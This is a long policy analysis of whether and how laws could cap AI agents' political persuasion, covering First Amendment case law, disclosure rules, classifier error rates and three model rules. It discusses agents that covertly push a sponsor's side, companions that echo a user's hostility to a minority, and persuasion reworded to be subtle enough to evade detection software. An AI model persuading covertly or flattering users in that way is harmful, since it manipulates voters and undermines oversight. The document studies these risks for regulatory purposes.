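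A vote is secret and can't be reversed the way a payment can, so a remedy for political influence has to take effect before the vote is cast. Frei and Sparzynski favour a duty of loyalty, which would require companies to prevent harmful dependence and protect users' safety. Such a duty could also forbid companies from using a user's attachment to an AI companion to promote a candidate. This would address the abuse of dependence more directly than a cap on conversations, and users could keep talking to the companion.

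Hidden sponsors undermine consent, because someone who agrees to talk with what they think is a neutral assistant hasn't agreed to talk with a campaign. Erikson worries that campaigns could use chatbots to present different messages and values to narrowly targeted groups. The main objection to making sponsors identify themselves is that anonymity protects people with unpopular opinions. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax.

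But anyone who took McIntyre's leaflet could see that its author wanted a particular vote, while a secretly sponsored assistant hides that there is an advocate at all. The argument from hidden sponsors is the most convincing of the four because it doesn't depend on how persuasive or addictive the agent is. However, it supports a duty to disclose and has little to do with how many conversations people have.

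The last argument is that a few companies could influence how millions of people think. Erikson adds that many popular chatbots are American. The US government could order these companies to interfere in other countries' elections, so most countries lack control over a growing source of political guidance. Barthold fears governments more than companies, because a government with power over AI output could decide what agents must say as well as what they can't. He asks readers to imagine their political enemies having that power.

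A cap that applied equally to every view would give a government less power than Barthold fears, but it would do little about concentration. If a company had 100 million users and the law allowed each of them three political conversations a month, the company could still hold 300 million a month, all slanted the same way. The independent audits that Erikson proposes would be more likely to reveal the slant.

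### The case against limits

Adults often want advice or a good argument. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that someone who knows only her own side of a case knows little of that. A conservative who spends every evening arguing with an agent that defends socialism is taking Mill's advice seriously, and a cap would stop her just as it would stop someone whose agent only flatters her. Erikson values voting advice from chatbots partly because it could reach young people, who are more likely than older people to use chatbots or find political information on social media. People also have more political questions in the days before a vote, so a monthly allowance would tend to run out when they need it most.

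People may talk politics with a friend or a pastor for as long as they like. US tax law has barred tax-exempt churches from endorsing candidates since 1954, but it has never limited how often a parishioner may visit. A deployer can reach far more people than a pastor can, which is a real difference between the speakers, but for the listener an hour with the agent is much like an hour with the pastor. A cap on her conversations therefore restricts her because of the deployer's reach.

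Caps could also cut people off from useful information and company. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, describes a New York bill, S 5668, that would shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours whenever they detected possible self-harm. A user with nobody else to talk to would lose her companion when she was most desperate. Even a cap on political topics alone could limit this kind of support, because personal troubles are often political too. A woman who fears that her husband will be deported may ask an agent about immigration policy every night, partly for information and partly for comfort, and the cap would count those conversations without distinguishing between the two purposes.

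A cap on political persuasion would require someone to decide which subjects are political. Barthold imagines a state ordering AI systems to refuse to discuss immigration raids, Gaza or the horrors of slavery. A cap could use some categories that election law already defines narrowly, such as messages urging a vote for a candidate, but contested social issues and identity topics have no such definition. A question about whether a pregnant woman can travel for an abortion is medical, legal and political at once.

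A rule that requires neutrality has a similar problem. If an agent may describe current law without limit but every argument for changing it counts towards the cap, the rule favours current law. An agent in 1910 that gave equal time to both sides of women's suffrage would have seemed neutral to many people then, but wouldn't now. Politicians also disagree about what neutrality means. A July 2025 executive order requires AI models bought by US federal agencies to be ideologically neutral, and singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. Leaving companies alone doesn't produce neutrality either, because they choose the slant themselves. This objection is therefore much stronger against rules about balance than against rules about disclosure.

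### When the user has nobody else to ask

A 20-year-old who lives with devout parents and has begun to doubt their religion might ask an AI agent, night after night, about scripture, other faiths and how people leave. Her friends belong to the same congregation, and she might lose her home if she asked any of them. Someone questioning his gender, or learning late in life about a parent's ethnicity, could be in the same position. Frei and Sparzynski list a perceived safe space for exploring personal and social matters among the benefits of AI companions, and they would keep blanket bans as a last resort.

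People who have religious doubts and can't discuss them with those around them would be among the most affected by a cap on identity topics. Most users rarely discuss religion with a chatbot and would never reach the limit, but these people would reach it quickly, and the law would in effect send them back to the people they can't talk to. To count their conversations, the company would also have to classify them, creating a record of their doubts that a parent, a hacker or a hostile government might obtain.

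Her isolation also makes an agent dangerous to her. If it pressed her to leave her religion, or to stay, nobody would contradict it. But limiting the number of conversations doesn't protect her from pressure. An agent could answer every question she asks, present what believers and former believers say, and never raise the subject itself. Rules about who starts the conversation and whose interests the agent serves would leave her free to keep asking.

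### Why a rule about political content faces strict review

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. Anthropic may stop Claude from discussing elections, but a state that ordered Anthropic to do so would have to justify the order in court. How much justification the state needs depends mainly on whether the rule is based on the content of speech.

In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town allowed political signs of up to 32 square feet but limited signs directing people to a small church's services to six square feet. Officials had to read a sign to know which limit applied, so the Supreme Court treated the rules as content-based and struck them down, without finding that the town disliked the church. Content-based rules face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the government must prove that it has a compelling purpose and that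 no less restrictive rule would achieve it. Judges are suspicious of these rules because officials could use them to protect themselves from criticism, and voters rely on political speech to decide whether to replace those officials.

A content-neutral rule, such as a ban on loudspeakers after ten at night, has to pass an easier legal test than a rule based on content. It must serve an important purpose, must not restrict much more speech than necessary, and must leave people other ways to communicate.

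A cap on political conversations is content-based, because software has to read a conversation before counting it, so the state would need good evidence of harm. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed correlation, not causation. No published trial shows that repeated political conversations keep adding to the effect of the first. A judge could also see disclosure as an obvious, less restrictive alternative, because telling people the agent's aim cut persuasion by half in one experiment.

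Showing that one-to-one persuasion works unusually well would not help a state defend a limit on it. Colorado once banned paying people to collect signatures for ballot petitions. In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the ban because it reduced one-to-one political conversation, and said that the Constitution protects the choice of the most effective means of persuasion.

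The closest recent ruling on a usage cap concerns a Virginia law that would have limited minors' daily time on social media. According to DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026), a federal court halted the law in February 2026, although it accepted that the state has a legitimate interest in protecting children online. But in June, a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis's blog, Techdirt, called that ruling a victory for moral panic. A state seeking to limit adults' conversations would have a weaker argument than either Virginia or Ohio.

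### Whether chatbot output is speech

All this depends on whether the First Amendment covers what an AI agent writes. The main ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after forming an attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she also found, the Free Speech Center reports, that users have a right to receive that output and that the company could rely on their right in its defence.

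The court never gave a final answer in the case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported a settlement in principle in January 2026. In October 2026, a widow suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (*Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, Law360).

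People who deny that AI output is speech often point to a lack of intent. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* cites a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, which described language models as combining words by probability, without any intent to communicate. The column concludes that the result isn't speech. Meetali Jain, whose organisation brought the *Garcia* suit, reaches the same conclusion for different reasons. Technology companies compare the output to video games and to the way social media platforms select posts, both of which courts have protected.

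In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman argues that Conway was plainly wrong to doubt that a chatbot's output is speech, because "speech" means strings of words. He thinks the court could reasonably have asked who was speaking. With a campaign chatbot, the speaker is clearly the campaign, which chose the aim and wrote the instructions. Campaigns therefore have the strongest claim to constitutional protection of any deployer, although their contacts would also be the easiest to cap.

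The speaker is harder to identify when a company's general assistant gives an opinion that nobody planned. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) offers a little guidance. Texas and Florida had restricted how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts for fuller analysis, but the majority treated selecting and arranging posts as expression and said a state may not override those choices to create a better balance of views. Barthold argues that companies make similar choices when they select training data and set rules for a model's answers. If he is right, a law requiring every assistant to be politically balanced would be very hard to defend in court.

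The *Moody* majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to a user's behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a choice delegated to an AI still expresses a human being's view. A California judge apparently reasoned similarly in August 2026, when he refused to block a law on personalised feeds for minors. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), he called the feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests, not free speech. A companion chatbot that agrees with whatever its user says is also a kind of mirror. If other judges accept the comparison, a rule against automatic agreement might survive a legal challenge more easily than a cap on how much a chatbot may argue.

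Listeners' rights could protect the conversation even if the agent has no rights and nobody counts as its author. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), one of Barthold's main examples, Americans had to tell the post office they wanted foreign communist propaganda before it would deliver any. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened the recipients, whatever rights the foreign senders had. A law that made adults register before discussing politics with an AI agent would be very similar. Goldman finds this argument uncomfortable in *Garcia*, where the listener was allegedly addicted to what he received and used it to harm himself. The same discomfort would arise with a user who can't stop arguing about politics.

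### When the state can require a notice

Governments can require people to state facts more easily than opinions. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require advertisements to include purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

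*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed the limits of that rule. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state programmes that included abortion. The Supreme Court found that the notice was not uncontroversial information about the centres' own services. California also required unlicensed centres to put a 29-word statement in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages, which the Court found too burdensome for the harm the state had shown.

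*Zauderer* concerned commercial advertising, so it may not cover a campaign's agent, which isn't selling anything. But *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) separately supports requiring notices that name a sponsor. It freed corporations to spend on elections but upheld, by eight votes to one, a requirement that election advertisements identify who is responsible for them. A rule requiring a short notice that a campaign runs the agent and wants a yes vote on Measure 12 should therefore have a fair chance in court. A rule requiring the agent's instructions to be quoted in full would be more vulnerable, because of their length and because they may reveal the campaign's strategy.

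General warnings are riskier still. In November 2025 a federal judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked Colorado's requirement that social media companies tell minors about the supposed health effects of their platforms, according to Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025). NetChoice, the trade association that won that ruling, sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a law requiring warnings about addictive features. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes those warnings as messages scripted by the state. The warning that AI can have motives beyond accuracy, which reduced persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, might face the same objection, and a company could deny that its agent has such motives.

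No court appears to have ruled on a free-speech challenge to a companion chatbot law. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a staff report from a technology commission in Virginia's legislature, said in August that it was too early to tell whether anyone would bring one. New York's new law is a likely target. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing an earlier version, called the ban on opinions and emotional appeals vague and the 12-hour memory limit arbitrary. It warned that even a tutor's "I think you did a great job" could break the law. Courts dislike vague rules about speech because companies worried about breaking them will forbid more than the law does.

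Other AI laws have already been challenged in court. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, complaining that the state wanted to "embed the state's preferred views" in them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department joined the suit on equal-protection grounds, and a court paused enforcement, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). But xAI failed to block Minnesota's ban on software that creates fake nude images of people. The judge stressed the harm from sexualised images, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. A state defending a cap on political conversation would have no comparably clear harm to cite.

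### The European approach

European law gives governments more freedom to set such limits. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as to express opinions, but it allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as protecting other people's rights. Judges ask whether a restriction is proportionate, meaning that its benefits justify the harm to free expression.

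In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights voted nine to eight to uphold the UK's ban on political advertising on television, which an animal rights group had challenged. The court accepted that wealthy groups could otherwise distort public debate, and noted that the animal rights group could still use other media, including the internet. The US Supreme Court had rejected similar reasoning in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), calling the idea of restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

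European governments could therefore limit campaigns' use of AI agents more easily, and the EU's labelling rules for political advertising already go further than most American ones. But the British ban restricts advertisers and leaves viewers free to watch as much politics as they like. A cap on conversations that users start would restrict the person receiving the information, and a government would find it harder to show that this is proportionate. The close vote in *Animal Defenders* suggests that even the ban on advertisers was near the limit of what the court would accept.

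### How much liberty each limit costs

Limits can apply to contact that the agent starts, to undisclosed sponsorship or to conversations that the user starts.

| Limit on | What the user loses | What the deployer loses | Position in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact the agent starts | Unrequested messages, which she could still invite | Some chances to open a conversation | Fairly strong if it covers every subject |
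| Undisclosed sponsorship | Nothing | Anonymity and some persuasive effect | Fairly strong if the notice is short and factual |
| Conversations the user starts | Information, argument and company she wants | Willing listeners | Weak, especially if it covers only politics |

A limit on contact that the agent starts is a small burden because the user can lift it. In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), another of Barthold's examples, the Supreme Court struck down a town's ban on knocking on doors to hand out leaflets, reasoning that each householder should decide whom to receive. That reasoning also supports a householder's right to turn visitors away. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Court allowed people to order a company to stop sending them mail. A user's instruction never to mention the election again would fit that precedent well.

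Exceptions could make a limit on unprompted messages harder to defend in court. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political callers challenged the US ban on automated calls to mobile phones, which exempted calls collecting government debts. The Supreme Court struck down the exemption because it favored some calls based on their content, but left the ban in place. A law that limited all unprompted messages except medicine reminders would be more humane than one without exceptions, but it would be open to the same challenge. Letting users choose which reminders they want would avoid most of the problem.

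Sponsorship disclosure doesn't restrict the user, and it helps her judge what she reads. Advocates do lose their anonymity, which could hurt a small group with unpopular opinions, but an exemption for individuals and small spenders would protect people like McIntyre. If disclosure makes a large campaign less persuasive, that is hard to count as a loss of liberty, because it happens through users learning something true.

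A limit on conversations that the user starts has much greater drawbacks, because both sides want the conversation and someone has to monitor it. The drawbacks are much smaller if the user sets the limit herself, since nobody is overruling her. JCOTS recommends that companies offer all users adjustable settings, with the riskier features off by default. A user who worries about her nightly arguments could then limit herself to two political conversations a week.

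Less restrictive limits, such as those on conversations the AI starts or replies a sponsor influences, would not cover a man who chooses to talk to an AI companion every evening and receives unsponsored sympathy for his complaints about a religious minority. JCOTS would give every user a default version with limited sycophancy, which would interfere with him much less than a cap on use. But he could switch to a more agreeable version, and the people who most enjoy agreement are probably the most likely to do so.

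## How a cap could be written

A law might read, "No AI agent may have more than three political conversations with the same user in any 30 days." To obey it, a company would need to know whether asking when the polls close counts as political, and whether a chat about a pay rise does if it mentions taxes once. It would also need to know whether the agent should refuse to answer, change the subject or only warn the user when a fourth political conversation starts. These details would affect users more than whether the limit was three, four or five.

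### The parts of a rule

A cap must specify which companies it covers. JCOTS compared two chatbot bills from Virginia's 2026 session. One covered anyone offering a companion chatbot in the state, and the other covered only operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide. A size threshold exempts small firms, but it would probably also exempt a chatbot built solely to persuade voters in a single race for governor. A threshold makes more sense for general assistants. JCOTS also wants chatbot laws to cover both developers and deployers. That would suit a cap on persuasion, because a campaign may write the instructions while another company runs the model.

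The definition of politics determines which users reach the limit. Zu counts any message that engages with public power, but excludes fiction and office politics. In his largest collection, elections accounted for 4.8% of political conversations and government services for 18.7%. Under Zu's definition, a man appealing a benefits decision could reach the limit without mentioning a candidate.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires a conversation to substantially involve politics and excludes passing mentions. The researchers' software also recorded whether the user was asking for the AI's own position. A law could use the same distinction to leave requested opinions out of the count. Neither definition lists religion or gender, so a cap on identity topics would need another definition.

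Even with a careful definition, the count can vary. Both works used conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. Under the stricter definition, 3.5% of US conversations counted as political, but under Zu's broader one, only 2.3% of those from North America did. The difference is probably due to the samples and the classifiers (software that sorts text into categories), which weren't the same. This suggests that a company could lower its count considerably through its choice of classifier.

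Lawmakers also have to decide which replies count as persuasion. They could look at the agent's instructions, the reply itself or its likely effect. Instructions are a good but imperfect guide to what an agent does. *AI Watchdog* (2026) used a script to instruct an AI to manipulate the user at certain points in a conversation. Human coders found the intended tactic in 88% of those turns, and manipulation in 2% of the turns scripted as neutral.

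An inspector who looks only at the reply can be misled, because an honest answer to a user who asks for the best case for rent control looks just like a campaign's. A test of likely effect would also count that answer as persuasion, and would require someone to predict how a particular user will react. The agent's instructions are therefore the best test for a sponsored agent, but an inspector can't use them to judge a companion that has no instructions on politics and agrees with its user anyway.

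When a user reaches the limit, the agent could refuse to discuss the topic, offer only neutral information, or tell her about the limit and let her continue. Refusal would reduce exposure most, but it would also burden the user most. Neutral information would still help her, but someone would have to define neutrality. A warning that she can dismiss would probably change little, judging by the gamblers, who mostly kept playing.

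The count should reset over a rolling period, as it does for recorded calls. But 30 days may be too short for the effects to disappear. In the UK experiments, around 40% of the change in opinion remained after a month, so much of the effect would remain when a user's next allowance began.

Exemptions could depend on a chatbot's design instead of its purpose, so that a company couldn't qualify by relabelling its product. JCOTS suggests exempting chatbots that nobody can use for more than three hours continuously, or that can't resume earlier conversations with retained memory. For persuasion, the three-hour exemption would be far too generous, since AI systems have changed people's opinions in under 15 minutes. Exempting agents without memory would be better, although such agents were persuasive in the single-conversation experiments.

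### What to count

A cap could be set in minutes, which are easy to record but only loosely related to influence. People who used ChatGPT for longer in the OpenAI and MIT trial finished more dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk, so the extra time may not have caused the dependence. An agent can write almost instantly, so a ten-minute cap would mostly limit how much the user could read. Slow readers would get less information in the same time, and a window left open during dinner might use up the allowance.

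A law could cap the number of conversations. Researchers know the effect of a single conversation best, because that is what most experiments measure. But a conversation can be any length. A deployer could keep one going for weeks, while a user who opens a new chat for every question could reach a limit of three in one evening. Longer conversations are also more likely to become political at some point. In Zu's largest collection, politics came up in 2.6% of conversations with one user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more.

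Persuasive replies are closer to what a cap is supposed to limit, since people in the debating experiments changed their opinions more when they received more factual claims. They are also the hardest unit to count. Users can't count them reliably. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when an AI pushed sponsored products, and only 14.6% did when the AI was told to hide its aim. Software would have to count them, and a deployer could evade it by making the persuasion subtler or packing several arguments into one reply.

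A word limit is much easier to check. The debating AI lost its lead over people when its messages were slower and shorter, but nobody has tested brevity alone, and even the slowed AI moved opinion by about 10 points. A deployer could respond to a word limit by sending more messages, linking to a long article or showing a chart. A limit on all replies would also make answers about tax forms and recipes too short to be useful, while a limit on political replies alone would again require a classifier.

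The deployer's system decides when to send a message that the agent starts, so it can count these messages exactly. They appear to create opportunities for persuasion. Before Velez and colleagues added an economics story and suggested topics to their platform, about 32 more people a week were encountering a mention of basic income. The researchers estimate that, at that pace, the share who had encountered one would have taken 11 more weeks to reach its final level of 60%. The story and suggestions were identical for all users and contained no hidden instruction to persuade; they only led people to the subject. A cap that counted notifications would therefore be easy to evade if it ignored either suggested questions on the home screen or replies ending in "Shall we talk about Measure 12 next?"

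Limiting the use of remembered details restricts how an agent argues, but not how often. The effect on persuasion is uncertain because researchers have tested arguments tailored to survey answers, but not to what a person has confided over a year. A company can log each time its system retrieves a stored detail, but it is much harder to tell whether the detail shaped the argument. An agent that knows a woman fears eviction can open with a general point about evictions and never mention her. It could also guess her fear from the way she writes, without retrieving anything.

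### How often a flag would be wrong

Any cap that applies only to political conversations needs software to find them, and a fairly accurate classifier can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose it catches 95% of political conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If a share p of all conversations is political, the share of flags that are correct is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)).

Politics in the broad sense came up in 5.75% of US conversations in Anthropic's September figures. At that rate, 5,750 out of 100,000 conversations would be political. The classifier would catch about 5,463 of them and wrongly flag about 4,713 of the other 94,250, so about 54% of its flags would be correct (5,463 out of 10,176).

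The rarer the target, the worse the result. The table applies the same classifier to 100,000 conversations each time, using Anthropic's figures.

| Target | Share of conversations | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, policy or social issues, September | 5.75% | 5,463 | 4,713 | 54% |
| Elections or voting, September | 0.51% | 485 | 4,975 | 9% |
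| Elections or voting, Election Day | 5% | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| Requests for a voting recommendation, September | 0.01% | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

The classifier is equally good in every row, and only the number of election conversations changes. A company that tested it on Election Day would find that half of its election flags were correct, and might not realise that about nine in ten had been wrong six weeks earlier. For 90% of flags to be correct in September, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 1,850 conversations unrelated to elections.

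These errors add up over a month. Suppose a user has three conversations a day and never mentions an election. With a 5% error rate, an average of 4.5 of her 90 conversations would be wrongly flagged. If the cap allowed three election conversations a month and the errors were independent, she would have a 66% chance of reaching a fourth flag and being refused help with something else. Now suppose 10,000 people each have three conversations a day, and 100 of them argue about elections every night while the rest never mention them. The cap would stop nearly all of the 100, but also about 6,600 of the others, so fewer than 2% of the people it stopped would be its intended targets.

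In practice, the classifier's errors would be concentrated among certain users. A novelist writing about a fictional senate might trigger it every day, while someone who only asks for recipes never would. Fewer people would be wrongly interrupted than if errors were independent, but some of them would lose the agent's help repeatedly.

Raising the limit from three to ten would reduce the user's chance of a wrongful refusal from 66% to about 0.5%, but ten conversations could be enough for most of the persuasion that repetition can achieve. If the limit stayed at three and the classifier's error rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, her chance would fall to about one in 900.

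A classifier's error rate may be tolerable when a flag triggers a disclosure but unacceptable when it triggers a cap. An unnecessary notice takes only a moment to read, while a mistaken refusal can leave someone without an answer she needs. Some rules need no classifier, such as one for a campaign's chatbot, because nearly all its conversations are about the campaign.

### What classifiers can detect

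Software is fairly good at recognising political text, especially when the text is public. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used a language model that correctly classified 97% of 500 posts as political or not. The researchers had picked the posts themselves, half political and half not, so the sample may have left out many posts that are hard to classify.

Messages to chatbots are harder to classify. Zu compared his AI classifier with human judgements of 3,000 messages. It caught 92.3% of the political messages but wrongly flagged 20.7% of the others. The second rate, which would be a serious problem for a cap, is probably lower in ordinary use, because the test sample contained far more political messages than ordinary use does, and perhaps more borderline ones too. Across all 4.3 million conversations, the classifier labelled 3.9% political. Even if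 all those labels had been wrong, it would have wrongly flagged only about 4% of the conversations that weren't political. A 5% error rate is therefore a slightly pessimistic assumption for software like his.

Zu labelled a whole conversation political if any one of its messages was, so longer conversations were more likely to be labelled political by mistake. If software wrongly flagged 1% of messages, a 20-message conversation would have an 18% chance of containing a wrong flag. Such errors may partly explain why he found more politics in longer conversations.

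Keyword lists are easier for outsiders to inspect than AI classifiers. Velez and colleagues used one to find conversations about the 2026 midterms, and it matched 0.74% of all conversations on their platform. They counted a candidate with a common surname only if the same message also mentioned an office or the election. But in Zu's data, a keyword list found only about half of the conversations that his AI classifier labelled political, and it flagged many that the classifier did not.

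Detecting persuasion is much harder than detecting politics. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested how well four language models could separate persuasive texts from others. They measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of persuasive texts a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. On English texts written by people, the models scored between 0.62 and 0.76. Half of the texts were persuasive, so flagging every text would have scored 0.67.

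When Modzelewski and colleagues had AI systems rewrite the persuasive texts to be subtler, the detectors' scores fell by 20% on average. The largest fall, for GPT-4.1 Mini on news articles, was from 0.74 to 0.40. Detection became easier when AI systems wrote persuasive texts freely or made existing ones more forceful. A cap based on such software would catch clumsy persuasion but encourage deployers to tell their agents to be subtle. The detectors were all older models, so newer ones may do better, but newer models may also write subtler persuasion.

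Software is also poor at identifying specific techniques. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) includes a classifier for 23 persuasion techniques, which scored 41.8 out of 100 on one version of F1 and 23.7 on another that counts rare techniques as much as common ones. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that reads an agent's own plan and shows the user its manipulative tactics. A classifier that used only the conversation did poorly, and its agreement with the correct labels was below 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison, the two AI models that Zu used to identify political messages agreed with each other at 0.80.

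*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It used software to look for six well-known principles of influence in messages written by AI, and human reviewers judged 87.3% of the software's decisions correct. But the reviewers were checking whether a given label fitted a message, which is easier than finding the technique unaided. The principles are also common in harmless messages, such as when a doctor cites her training to recommend a vaccine, so recognising one doesn't show that an agent is pursuing an aim against the user's interests.

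### Three model rules

The following rules are illustrations, written to avoid some of these problems. "Political" here means concerning elections, candidates, parties or public policy.

> **Contact rule (illustration).** An AI agent may send a user no more than three unsolicited political messages in any 30 consecutive days. Notifications, news digests and suggested questions count as messages. The user may lower the limit to zero or remove it.

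> **Sponsor rule (illustration).** If anyone pays or instructs an AI agent to favour one side of a political question, the agent must say who did so and which side it favours. It must do this before its first reply in each conversation, after every ten replies and whenever the user asks.

A memory rule could read: "An AI agent may not use personal details to choose or word an argument for one side of a political question if it learned those details in an earlier conversation, more than 12 hours ago, or from anyone other than the user. It may use them if the user asks it to in the same conversation."

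The contact rule still needs a way to identify political messages, but errors do less harm here. The deployer can check notifications before sending them and doesn't examine the user's own questions. If the software wrongly flags a notification, the user misses a message she never asked for.

For the sponsor rule, the notice at the start matters more than the interval between repeats. Virginia's two bills would have required a pop-up every 30 minutes, and *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three consumer and child-protection groups, proposes a notice every hour. A 14-minute conversation like those in the debating experiments would end before either notice repeated. Repeating the notice after a set number of replies, instead of minutes, would tie it to the amount of argument. Starting each conversation with a notice also matches the experiment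 in which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a statement of intent halved persuasion.

The memory rule combines New York's twelve-hour limit, which covers only what the user has told the agent, with an idea from a model law by Winters and colleagues. Their law bars the agent from basing replies on personal data from elsewhere unless an express request makes that necessary and the user has clearly consented. It lets the agent use anything the user has typed, so a campaign could still use what a voter has confided to the agent.

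Winters and colleagues' definition of personal data also excludes information lawfully available from government records, which might include parts of a voter file. Their ban on using chat logs to target advertisements covers only those for products and services, so it probably wouldn't cover advertisements for a candidate. The memory rule therefore covers details from any source.

### Five hard cases

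None of the three rules suits every case.

| Case | Contact rule | Sponsor rule | Memory rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter studying a ballot measure for hours | No effect on her questions | Applies only if someone sponsors the agent | May make answers less useful |
| Debate tutor | May block practice reminders | Requires needless notices | Little effect |
| Companion echoing hostility to a group | Misses most of it | Misses it | Misses most of it |
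| Campaign chatbot | Limits approaches, but not nightly chats | Fits well | Fits well |
| User seeking support about faith or gender | Leaves support alone | Misses religious sponsors | Protects her only in political arguments |

A voter who spends three hours discussing a ballot measure with an agent would suffer most under a cap on minutes or conversations. The three model rules would barely restrict her. Anthropic found that people were particularly likely to want help deciding on measures like this, so the main risk to her comes from the memory rule. If she told the agent last month that she rents her flat, it couldn't use that to explain why the measure might be good for her unless she asked. Many users wouldn't know to ask. The agent could offer to take her circumstances into account, but a deployer promoting one side would have it make that offer as often as possible.

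A debate tutor argues for positions to give its student practice. The sponsor rule would cover it if the school's instructions told it to defend rent control, even though the student already knows why it is defending that position. An exemption for agents whose users choose the side would solve this. The exemption would have to require a real choice, because otherwise a campaign could add a button reading "Argue for Measure 12" and call its chatbot a tutor. Under the contact rule, a weekly reminder to practise the case against rent control would count as political unless the student had asked for it.

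The rules would have almost no effect on the companion whose user grows more hostile to a religious minority, because he starts the conversations and nobody sponsors them. The companion may remember his grievances, but it repeats them in sympathy and seldom needs to argue. Extending the contact rule to identity topics would stop it from asking about his neighbours unprompted, which might help a little. A cap on identity conversations would cover his, but it would also restrict everyone who discusses religion for better reasons.

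A rule about how the companion responds would be more useful here than any count. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) uses software to label whether an AI's reply challenges, qualifies, accepts or amplifies what the user said. Regulators could use similar labels to test whether a companion amplifies hostile claims about a group. The software was good at identifying which side of a question a reply took, with an F1 score of 91.2 out of 100. But AI models defending assigned positions played the users in the study's debates, and a lonely man's complaints may be much harder to label than a debater's arguments. The test should also allow the companion to be kind to him about losing his job while declining to blame the minority for it.

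A campaign chatbot is the easiest case. It has a sponsor and a side, so the sponsor rule fits it exactly, and the memory rule stops it from turning a voter's illness into an argument about health policy. The contact rule limits how often it can approach her. None of the rules stops her from arguing with it every night, and repeated conversations could make up for the influence the campaign loses because of the notice. A legislature that found this unacceptable would still need a cap on conversations. The cap would be easier to write for this chatbot than for any other because it needs no classifier, but it would still override the choice of a voter who wants to talk.

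The contact rule and the memory rule let a user discuss her religious doubts or her gender for as long as she likes. The agent may remember what she said and ask how a difficult talk with her parents went. Both rules would do more harm if lawmakers added identity topics to the definition of "political". Her agent might then be unable to check on her more than three times a month, or to recall her doubts when she asked for reasons to stay in her religion or leave it.

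The sponsor rule, by contrast, covers too little in her case. A religious organisation could, without telling doubters, instruct an agent to keep them in the faith, because the question isn't about elections or policy. Extending this rule alone to identity topics would fix that at no loss to users. A small congregation might object to identifying itself, especially where its members face persecution, so the extension would need an exemption for groups at risk.

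### Why no study supplies the number

The contact rule's limit of three is a placeholder taken from the American rule on recorded calls. Intervals for similar notices vary widely across laws and proposals. Virginia's bills set the interval at 30 minutes, Winters and colleagues at one hour, JCOTS at two hours for its break reminders, and New York at three hours. The longest interval is six times the shortest, which suggests that research has not identified a point at which chatbot use becomes harmful.

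To choose a limit from evidence, researchers would need to know how much each further conversation adds to the persuasive effect. Velez and colleagues come closest to comparing different amounts of political exposure over several weeks, but they compared roughly one brief aside with two, so their results can't show whether to set the limit at three conversations or ten.

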